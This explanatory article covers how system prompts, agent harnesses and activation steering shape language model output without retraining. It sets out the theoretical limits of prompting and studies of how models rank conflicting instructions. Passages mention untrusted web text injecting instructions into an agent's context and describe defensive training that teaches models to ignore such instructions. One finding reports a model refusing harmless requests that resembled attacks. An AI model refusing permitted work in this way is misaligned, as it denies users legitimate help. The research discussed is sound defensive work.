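# Steering a language model with text instead of training, and removing unwanted associations from prompts

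## What a text harness is and how it differs from training

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, a model might process "unhelpful" as "un", "help" and "ful". At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

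Everything the model reads before it produces its next token is the context. Suppose the context is "What is the capital of Italy? Answer:" and only two continuations are in play, "Rome" with a logit of 6 and "Roma" with a logit of 2. The formula raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives "Rome" a probability of about 98%. Now put "Reply in Italian." at the front. The logits might become 3 and 6, and "Roma" would have a probability of about 95%. (The figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.)

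The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output, are the same in both cases. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write the relation as y = LMₘ(c), where c is the context, y the output and m the particular model. A developer can therefore change y either by changing c, which is text, or by changing m, which requires training.

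Training usually goes in stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the question "What is the capital of Italy?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because questions on worksheets come in lists. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. After fine-tuning on many questions paired with helpful replies, the same model answers "Rome". Most people only use models that have been fine-tuned this way, usually with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, such as "You are the assistant of a tax-advice service. Keep answers short."

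### The meaning of "harness"

The system prompt is part of a larger layer of text and software that engineers now call the harness. The word came into wide use with agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly and act between calls, such as by searching the web or editing a file. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. It credits the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of posts by Vivek Trivedy at the software company LangChain.

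"Harness" has an older technical sense that is still in use. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from armour and the tack of draught animals to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then adopted the word for suites that run a system through standard tasks and score the results. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act.

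Definitions vary in breadth even within the newer sense. Barbaste and colleagues define the harness as everything except the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as code that builds prompts, manages the system prompt and calls tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses the continuity it provides, which turns a text-completion engine that keeps nothing between calls into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, give the broadest definition, which includes system prompts, tool descriptions, control logic and the choice of the underlying model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, acknowledge that there is no agreed definition. They propose eight components and exclude the weights, the training data and the environment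 the agent works on.

Macedo's definition is the strictest. A system has an agent harness only if it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools that can change something outside it, selects what enters the context according to the task, and includes at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A chatbot with only a system prompt does not qualify. But its system prompt affects the model in the same way as an agent's does, so a broader definition is more useful for studying steering. Under that definition, the harness is everything around the model that determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output.

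Text harnesses and training are also not fully separate. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers train some models together with a particular harness. An instruction may then work well partly because training has already adapted the model's weights to similar instructions.

### Words the model reads and code that runs regardless

The text harness is the part of the harness that works through words the model reads: the system prompt, examples, tool descriptions, notes and reminders. The rest is code. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lays out the cycle that mainstream coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex share, and it shows where the two parts meet:

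1. The harness sets up the system prompt and connects the tools.
2. It assembles the current context.
3. It calls the model.
4. It routes the model's output either to the user as a final answer or to a tool.
5. It collects the tool's result.
6. It checks whether the accumulated text has grown too long, shortens it if so, and goes back to assembling the context.

Code carries out all these steps. The text harness takes effect only during the model call, through the context the code assembles.

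Gertler and colleagues illustrate their components with an agent that does research in a web browser. Its written instructions tell it to prefer primary sources, record web addresses and flag conflicting evidence. Its code lets it search and read freely, blocks file uploads until the user approves them, and ends the run at a time limit. The model can disregard the instruction and cite secondary sources, but it cannot upload a file without approval. Gertler and colleagues therefore describe written guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". Macedo's fourth condition makes the same distinction by counting a cap on the number of tool calls as a control, but not a polite request.

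Code defines what a tool does, but the model gets its information about the tool from a written description, and small changes to that description can change what the model accomplishes with the tool.

Developers disagree about how much of a harness should be text. Pan and colleagues moved the plan of a run out of code and into a readable document that sets out the roles, the stages, when to retry and what evidence is sufficient. They kept tests, parsers, permissions and sandboxes (closed-off areas where an agent's commands can't damage anything outside) in code, since these need exact and repeatable behaviour. Barbaste and colleagues, by contrast, compared versions of the same coding agents a few months apart and found that rules of behaviour had moved from the prompt into configuration settings. The two findings are compatible if rules that need judgement belong in text and those that must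 hold every time belong in code, but many rules involve both judgement and guarantees.

This division also limits what comparing harnesses can show about text. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which the same model solved 2% of tasks in one coding harness and 12% in another. The test compared whole harnesses, text and code together, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the text.

### Text and weights in practice

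Suppose the tax-advice service has to change a figure because a tax allowance has risen. If the figure is in the system prompt, someone edits it, and the next conversation uses the new one. If the model learned the old figure in training, the developer must train it again or edit the weights directly, and either procedure can disturb other abilities. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the movement from weights to text and software, concludes that in many practical systems work on prompts is substantially cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. That saving comes from making changes more easily, but the model has to process the prompt at every use, and the prompt takes up room in a finite context. Long contexts can also make answers worse, and the review cites evidence that models retrieve information poorly from the middle of a long text. Training may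 therefore be the better choice for a short behaviour that every user needs and that will not change for years.

A prompt is also easier to audit than a habit learned in training. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the service's instruction to keep answers short, whereas a trained habit is spread over billions of weights and isn't written down in any sentence. Auditors still have to test the model to learn what effect the instruction has.

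A change made with text is easy to undo. If a developer deletes the sentence that caused it, the model behaves as it did before in any new conversation. A single change made by training can't be removed on its own this way. A developer who has kept the old weights can go back to them, but that discards everything the later training achieved.

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, whereas anyone who can write into the context can steer a model with text. Zhou and colleagues describe settings at the user, project and organisation levels, which let one model serve many groups under different rules without changing its weights. Strangers can also write into the context, because the text of any web page an agent opens enters it. Gertler and colleagues count this among the main ways untrusted instructions reach a model.

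The main difference between text and training is that text affects a model only while it is in the context. The harness must therefore supply an instruction again in every new session. Within a long session, the model may lose a request the user made early on when the harness shortens older messages. A trained habit needs no reminder, but it is present for every user, including those who find it a nuisance. Developers can use context distillation to train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt, but the behavior is then harder to edit.

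According to Zhou and colleagues, another advantage of external constraints is that they can enforce a behaviour every time, whereas training only makes it more probable. This is true of the coded harness, but a written instruction works by shifting token probabilities, so like training, it only makes a behaviour more probable.

### Activation steering

A third approach changes neither the weights nor the prompt. An engineer with access to the running model can alter its activations, the intermediate values it produces while computing its logits. *Activation Addition* (2023) describes an early method that uses a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", to define a direction among the activations. Adding a scaled version of that direction to the activations shifts the sentiment, topic or style of the output. *Mind the Coherence Gap* explains a later variant, in which researchers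 first identify directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm, and then strengthen or weaken one of them.

Like a prompt, activation steering is lightweight and easy to reverse because it leaves the weights unchanged. It also has an adjustable strength setting, which a prompt lacks. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service seldom have, and it leaves no text in the context for someone to inspect later.

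### Two questions about one prompt

Imagine that the tax-advice service writes this system prompt:

> You are Captain Reed, the assistant of a tax-advice service. Answer in at most 60 words. Do not flatter the customer. Do not mention our rival, Norvane.

While the weights stay fixed, these four sentences may determine some parts of the assistant's behaviour better than others. The word limit is a countable rule, so a few lines of code can check whether the output follows it. "Do not flatter" is a dispositional rule, meaning an instruction about manner or character. Someone has to judge whether a reply follows it, and it may conflict with a habit of agreeableness that the model learned in training. It is also unclear whether any wording could make a model give sound tax advice if its training had taught it little about tax.

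The other question is how a developer can keep a prompt's intended effect without the unwanted associations its words bring. The service chose "Captain" for a brisk, confident tone, but the assistant may also begin to promise customers "smooth sailing" and to "chart a course" through their deductions. This is semantic leakage, the influence of a prompt word's meaning on parts of the output to which it is irrelevant. The prompt's last sentence carries a related risk. It is a negative instruction, one that names something the model must not say or do, so it adds to the context the name that the service wants to keep out of the answers.

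To test the effect of "Captain", the developer can start by writing a second prompt that differs only in using "Ms Reed", putting the same customer questions to both, and counting the nautical phrases in the replies. Two prompts that differ only in the wording under test are called matched prompts. If the nautical phrases disappear and the brisk tone remains, the rank was unnecessary. If the tone disappears too, the developer has to get it from other wording.

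## How a prompt changes a model's output, and what no prompt can do

Two complementary accounts describe how a prompt changes the output of a model with fixed weights. In the Bayesian account, the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In the implicit-update account, which concerns the network's internal computation, the prompt has the same effect on the output as a small, temporary edit to the weights. Both accounts also help explain why prompts cannot produce certain behaviours.

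### A prompt as evidence

Training text comes from a great many sources, such as worksheets, novels, tax leaflets, blunt reviewers and flattering salesmen. The best predictions therefore depend on which source probably produced the text so far. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, call each source a task and describe the ideal predictor as a weighted average over tasks:

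P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | task, context) × P(task | context)

The sum is over all the tasks in training. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(task | context) is proportional to the task's share of the training data times the probability that the task would produce this context.

As an invented example, suppose a base model is given the context "What is the capital of Italy?" In its training data, 90% of the texts with this question are worksheets, which go on to another question, and 10% are quizzes with answers. "Answer:" comes next in 1% of the worksheets and 50% of the quizzes. Worksheets that continue with "Answer:" therefore make up 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the texts, and quizzes that do so make up 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050. If a user adds "Answer:" to the prompt, the probability of a quiz rises from 10% to 0.050 / 0.059, or about 85%. The same account applies to speakers, so "You are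 Captain Reed" raises the weight of texts in which captains speak, along with whatever else those texts contain.

Training pushes a network towards this ideal because developers score its predictions with log loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each actual token. Average log loss reaches its minimum only when the network's predictions equal the weighted average above. Small networks come close in experiments where researchers choose the tasks and can calculate the ideal exactly. For a language model, nobody can list the tasks in the training text. Genewein and colleagues say a real model may depart from the ideal because of limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation.

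On this account, if the target is a single task that had some probability in training, some long enough prompt will put nearly all the weight on that task and bring the predictions close to the best possible. This is not guaranteed when the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike that of any task in training. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues (2024) that fit the latter case. Prompts in those experiments brought out skills that a model already had but did not teach it new ones.

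### The coin example

Coin tosses give a simple example of the trouble with mixtures. Suppose a predictor is trained on many sequences of tosses, each from a different coin, with the coins' probabilities of heads spread uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the ideal predictor for this training gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss.

A developer now wants the uniform-coin predictor to predict a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both this predictor and the ideal one for the new coin start at 0.5. After one head, the bias is 0.8 with probability 0.8, so the ideal prediction for heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The uniform-coin predictor gives 0.667. After ten heads, the bias is almost certainly 0.8, so the ideal prediction is about 0.80. The uniform-coin predictor gives 0.917, because its training also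 included coins with biases such as 0.95 and 0.99.

The developer can try to fix this with a prompt made of tosses. A prompt with *a* heads and *b* tails only adds to the counts, so the prediction becomes (h + a + 1)/(n + a + b + 2). The table shows the effect of a prompt with two heads and two tails.

| Tosses after the prompt | Ideal for the target | Uniform-coin predictor, no prompt | The same, with two heads and two tails as prompt |
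|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.813 |
| 100 heads | 0.80 | 0.990 | 0.972 |

All these figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. The prompt brings the prediction after ten heads close to the target, but makes the prediction after one head much worse. No other choice of tosses works either. To start at 0.5, the predictor needs a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails, but each extra pair weakens its response to the first head, which was already slightly too weak. A lopsided prompt such as three heads starts the predictor at 0.8, which is right for one of the two coins and badly wrong for the other. After any finite prompt, a long enough run of heads also moves the prediction towards 1, while the ideal prediction never goes above 0.8.

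The reason is that the target needs two separate peaks in the predictor's weights, at biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The uniform-coin predictor starts with equal weight on every bias, and no sequence of tosses can reshape these weights into more than one peak. Genewein and colleagues prove this for any starting weights whose logarithm is a concave curve.

This problem doesn't arise when the target is a single coin. If the coin has bias 0.2, a prompt of 19 heads and 79 tails makes the predictor assign heads a probability of 20/100, and one more head raises that only to 21/101, or about 0.208. With a longer prompt in the same proportion, the prediction would change even less.

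The failure depends on what the predictor learned in training and on what its prompts can express. If training had contained only coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that runs the prompt as a program, so a prompt can produce any mixture, although they call the construction artificial. A language model has some of this flexibility. A user can write "the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time", which a sequence of heads and tails can't express, but the model still needs enough skill at probability to work out that the chance of heads after one head is 0.68.

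### Learned vectors and real words

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so its vectors come from a fixed list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that need not match any token's embedding, which an optimiser adjusts until the model does well on a set of training examples.

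The Captain Reed prompt is a hard prompt, like any system prompt that a person writes. A soft prompt leaves the model's weights fixed, but making one is closer to training than to writing, because the tax-advice service would need training examples and access to the model's input layer, and nobody could read the result.

Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and an LSTM (an older type) on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with uniformly random biases. They then tried all 64 possible hard prompts of six tosses, soft prompts of six vectors, and several ways of changing the weights. For a single coin of bias 0.2, the soft prompt reached the best possible performance, but no hard prompt did. For the mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no hard or soft prompt reached it, even when the soft prompts had 25 vectors. Training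 all the weights succeeded. On the transformer, so did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small correction added to existing weight matrices.

Soft prompts also made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict tosses almost as well as the ideal predictor, though only up to the sequence length used in tuning. The Bayesian account doesn't explain this, because an untrained network has no training tasks to choose between. Vectors outside the vocabulary can evidently produce internal values in a network that no real token produces.

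If a theorem below shows that no soft prompt can do something, then no hard prompt can either, because the vectors of a hard prompt are also a possible soft prompt. But a proof that some soft prompt succeeds doesn't imply that any wording will.

### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal predictor outputs, but not how a network produces that output. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. For each token, the attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens in the context. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Other tokens can therefore affect the MLP's output for a given token only through the vector that comes out of attention.

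Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, use this to move the prompt's effect from the input into the weights. Let x be the token that the block is processing and C the context before it. Let A(C, x) be the attention output with the context, A(x) the output without it, and δA the difference A(C, x) − A(x). In a simplified block, the output with the context is exactly the same as the output without it if W + ΔW takes the place of W, where

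ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖ is the length of the vector A(x), which must not be zero. Since W δA is a column and A(x)ᵀ is a row, every row of ΔW is a multiple of A(x)ᵀ. This makes ΔW a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero change to W. Many matrices would reproduce the prompt's effect, and this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

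In the proof, multiplying ΔW by A(x) produces the factor A(x)ᵀA(x) = ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W δA. So (W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W δA = W A(C, x), and the rest of the MLP receives the same input as it did with the prompt.

An invented example shows why the update is specific to one input. Let W be the identity matrix, let A(x) be (1, 0), and suppose the prompt changes A(x) to (1, 2). Then ΔW has a 2 in its bottom-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the edited weights turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), as required. But if another token's attention output without the prompt is (0, 1), the edited weights leave it unchanged, whereas the real prompt would probably have changed it. That token needs its own ΔW, as does every other token in every block.

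The update lasts only as long as the prompt because the stored W never changes. ΔW just describes the edit to W that would have had the same effect as the prompt.

Real blocks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The equivalent edit then includes a vector as well as the rank-1 matrix. Dherin and colleagues point out that the vector resembles those used in activation steering, and that the matrix resembles the edits researchers use to change single facts in a model. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, every block and the layer normalisation that standard transformers use.

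Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the context holds input-output pairs and the model predicts the output for a new input. The two ways of computing the answer differed by about a millionth. When the researchers fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same pairs, the real and implicit updates reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. Innocenti and Achour also confirmed their own version on linear regression, but they had not tested it on a model trained on language, and it covers generating one token at a time.

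The identity is algebra and holds equally for a network with random weights and for a prompt of gibberish, so it is not evidence of learning. It is useful because it shows that a prompt affects a token only through the output of attention. It also shows why a developer can't simply save a prompt as a permanent edit. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate such an edit in a one-layer model by fitting a single fixed update to as many as 100 sample tokens. The update worked better on new tokens when it was fitted to more samples, but it remained an approximation.

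### Transformers that a prompt can turn to any task

Several theorems seem to imply that prompts can do anything. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that for any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. The class contains all sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

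The proof works by building a giant lookup table. Wang and colleagues round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. They number these functions and design a transformer whose weights already encode all of them. The prompt only supplies the number of the function to apply.

No company trains such a model. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated the prompt size that a later construction of this type, by Hu and colleagues (2025), would need to memorise just two short input–output pairs. With vectors the size of those in BERT, a language model from 2018, the prompt size would exceed 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

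### Limits for a transformer with given weights

Wang and colleagues show how to choose two examples for a given single-layer transformer so that no soft prompt of any length makes it produce both required outputs. The two inputs, (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₀), end in the same token, and each has its own required output at x₀.

At x₀, the attention output is a weighted average of a contribution from the example and a contribution from the prompt. The layer computes the prompt's contribution from the same prompt and the same x₀ in both examples, so its direction is the same and only its strength can differ. Wang and colleagues pick the examples so that no single direction can correct both outputs, which means that no prompt can correct both. Changing the MLP's weights can, because the MLP can then process the two attention outputs differently. In their experiments, adding more vectors to the prompt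 stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length, while fine-tuning the MLP almost eliminated it.

The original proof assumes that certain weight matrices have full rank, meaning that they lose no information. Meyer and colleagues object that this is false of real models, since the relevant matrix in BERT has rank 64 although the vectors have 768 entries. They prove a stronger version without the assumption, which also covers layers with several attention heads and outputs that need only be approximately right, but it still applies to only one layer. In a deeper model, the first layer can mix information from x₁ or x₂ into the vector at x₀, so that later layers no longer receive the same vector in both cases.

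Wang and colleagues have a result for models with many layers, but it requires every layer to shrink the differences between its inputs. Under that condition, no prompt can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output vector. This is a weak restriction for text, because two slightly different vectors can still make the same next token the most likely.

Meyer and colleagues ask how many arbitrary question–answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise. Their main theorems apply to transformers of any depth, including those in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most current language models. Similar prompts give similar outputs, so prompts of a given length can produce only a limited number of noticeably different sets of answers, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Once the number of pairs exceeds a constant times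 the prompt's length divided by the length of a pair, the share of possible sets that prompts of that length can produce falls exponentially. A developer who wants to store twice as many unrelated facts should therefore expect to need a prompt about twice as long. The same limit applies to soft prompts.

Another of their theorems caps the number of pairs, however long the prompt is. They present it as a formal proof of the decline in performance that users see with long contexts, but the cap is too high to explain much of that decline. Apart from smaller terms, the cap grows as (2Lr)ᵈ, where L measures how strongly the output can change with the input, r is the greatest length of a token's vector and d is the number of entries in the vector. If 2Lr were only 2, a model with BERT's 768 entries would have a cap of roughly 10²³¹ pairs (arithmetic from the formula). The performance of real models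 declines long before they reach that number.

Both theorems are about arbitrary answers. A model that can already add needs only the prompt "add these numbers" to answer an unlimited number of addition questions correctly, because its weights contain the rule that the answers follow. The prompt has to supply the information that the weights lack.

### Theorems about real words

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed results on hard prompts. It defines a task as a finite set of queries, each with one required answer. A developer places the same prompt before every query, and the prompt succeeds if the model's average log loss on the required answers is below a chosen threshold.

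Deciding whether a successful prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query, provided that the prompt's length is limited to a polynomial in the length of the answers. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Unless P = NP, prompt-optimisation software therefore cannot be guaranteed to always find the best prompt quickly. However, the proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in a specially built transformer, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to find a good prompt for an ordinary model.

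Yu and colleagues also prove that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with low loss when given prompts of polynomial length. This is consistent with the universality results because the conditions differ. Some universality proofs use soft prompts, and others use a transformer built for the purpose. Yu and colleagues also prove a positive result for hard prompts when the answers have a maximum length and the designer of the transformer knows the queries in advance.

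Their theorems on prompt length depend on how attention divides its weight among tokens. Each token gets a share proportional to *e* raised to its attention score. As a hypothetical example, suppose a 20-token query follows a 10,000-token prompt. If all tokens have equal scores, the query gets 0.2% of the weight. If the query's tokens score 8 points higher than the prompt's, they get about 86%. With a prompt of ten million tokens, the same advantage gives them only 0.6%. When the model's parameters are fixed, scores can differ by only a limited amount, so a long enough prompt always leaves the query with almost none of the attention weight.

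When the prompt is far longer than the answer, a prompt that produces a certain answer to one query will produce it almost as readily for any other query with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". How much longer the prompt must be depends on the model. As the example shows, a large difference in scores can put the required length well beyond the context that a deployed model accepts.

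As an answer grows, its own tokens join the context and dilute a short prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's (in proportion to its square root, for example), the average loss per token ends up nearly the same with the prompt as without it. The theorem compares predictions that follow the same earlier text, so a short prompt can still control a long answer by controlling how it starts. For example, "Reply in Italian" may matter only for the first sentence, after which the Italian already written keeps the reply in Italian.

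Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in a fixed proportion to the answer's, which can avoid both problems. The proof doesn't fully support this recommendation, because it shows only that some transformers benefit on some tasks.

Their last main theorem concerns whether a prompt that did well on sample queries will also do well on new ones. To guarantee this, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the prompt's length. For prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula works out to about 945,000 samples to be 95% sure that the success rate on new queries is within ten percentage points of the measured one. The number is so high because the formula covers every possible prompt of that length, so the guarantee holds even if a developer searched through all of them for the best score. For a single prompt written before anyone looked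 at the samples, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 185 samples.

### Where deployed models depart from the proofs

Some of the theorems' assumptions fail for almost every product. The results on very short and very long prompts describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, but a deployed model has a maximum context length. Most of the limits also concern producing one exact vector or token, whereas a tax question has many acceptable answers, and a prompt succeeds if it makes any of them likely.

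Deployed models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps enter the context, so the final answer is based on much more text than the developer wrote. A proof about a single pass through the network doesn't cover this process. The process may still fail, but a two-example dataset on which a single layer fails is weak evidence that it will.

The Bayesian account has a different weakness because it describes a model that predicts its training text, but fine-tuning also trains assistants to obey system prompts. An instruction may therefore work even if nothing similar was common in the original training text.

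One limit holds despite all these objections because it follows from counting alone. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens and 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question, so 50-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the 100-token answers. Most of the rest are gibberish that nobody wants. But suppose the tax-advice service needs to reproduce a table of this year's allowances, and the figures were not in the model's training data. Someone then has to put the table in the context, because no short instruction will reliably make the model produce the figures.

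## How a model weighs the instructions it is given

A system prompt can overrule a user's message only because developers trained the model to give it priority. The model reads both as tokens in one context, and a standard transformer has no built-in rule that ranks one message above another. A base model, which lacks this training, might continue the Captain Reed prompt with a description of the captain's ship. A developer who writes a text harness therefore depends on earlier training that taught the model to follow such instructions.

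### Training a model to rank its instructions

The harness marks where each message starts and what kind it is. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds: system messages written by the developer, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs such as search results. It argues that the models of the time often gave all this text the same priority. It ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from third parties.

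Most lower-ranked instructions are harmless, so a model that ignored all of them would be useless. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the model should reply in Spanish. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. An instruction is misaligned if it contradicts a higher-ranked one or has nothing to do with it. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it can't continue while ignoring them.

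For aligned instructions, they had a model write compound requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish", split each into parts and spread the parts over different message levels. They then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked instruction. They produced some of these answers through context distillation, using an extra system message that told the model to treat any instructions inside a text as part of the text.

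Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples along with ordinary training data, and compared it with a version trained only on the ordinary data. The ranking examples improved resistance to conflicting instructions by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of conflict left out of training. Scores on general ability stayed about the same. However, in two tests, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests written to look like attacks or forbidden questions.

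Training the model to follow the ranking of instructions worked much better than using only a system message that set out the ranking and asked the model to follow it, although adding the message to the trained model sometimes helped further. This is the most direct evidence that the model follows the ranking mainly because of its weights.

Later projects use more levels or other training methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a level for individual users' settings between the developer's prompt and the user's messages. Many of its training examples include harmless tool text, so the model doesn't learn to treat all tool text as hostile. *HIPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on pairs of system and user prompts, some of which conflict. In one conflicting pair, the system prompt forbids direct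 answers and requires guiding questions, but the user wants a plain fact.

### OpenAI's published ranking

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, links to the edition of 18 December 2025 and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. These names differ slightly from those Wallace and colleagues use. The tax-advice service's system prompt would count as developer text, which ranks below OpenAI's root and system rules.

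OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that users and developers can't override root and system rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Most other policies are defaults, which can be overridden. For example, a default discourages abuse, but a user who asks for a comic roast should generally get one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, describes two rules for conflicts within a level: explicit instructions override implicit ones, and later instructions override earlier ones. That edition also told models to ignore instructions in untrusted data by default.

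The Model Spec sets out what OpenAI wants its models to do, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model actually follows a ranking of instructions.

### Tests with harmless conflicts

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models from 2024 handled conflicting rules. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences", or English and French. Swapping which rule was in the system prompt and which was in the user's message doubled the number of test cases to 1,200. Code checked which rule each reply followed.

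The table gives the percentage of replies that followed only the higher-priority rule, except in the first column of figures, where the model had just one rule to follow. In the last column, the user's message contained the guidance on priority and labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2".

| Model | One rule alone | Conflict, priority rule in system prompt | Same, plus "You must always follow this constraint" | Rules labelled and priority stated |
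|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 75.1 |

The models could follow the rules, but putting a rule in the system prompt did little to make them follow it over a conflicting one. The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to training on a ranking of instructions. Labelling the rules and stating which took priority helped much more than using the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues found that a written ranking is weak, but their tests included text written to get around the ranking, so the two findings are compatible. Labelling is hard to use in a product because a developer can't label a rule that a user hasn't written yet.

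Many of the models' choices came from tendencies unrelated to the instructions' priority. When two conflicting rules were both in the user's message, all six models tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, write ten or more sentences rather than very few, and leave out keywords rather than include them. A developer who tests only "write in lowercase" in the system prompt could easily conclude that the model followed the rule because of its placement. Testing the opposite rule as well would reveal the tendency.

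The models seldom mentioned the conflict. In the plain system-prompt condition, the share of replies that mentioned it ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two, but the gains were inconsistent.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The test used 41 harmless conflicts over matters such as language, format, tone and tense. When there was only one rule, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When rules conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the best model.

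A model may follow a rule in the system prompt only because it prefers that rule or read it first. To account for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message, and subtracted the compliance rate in that setup from the rate with one rule in the system prompt. The difference shows how much authority the system prompt itself adds. It was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for Gemma-4-E4B, but close to zero for Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-3-27B. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models it was negative, at −0.15 to −0.29, so a rule had less influence in the system prompt than in the user's message.

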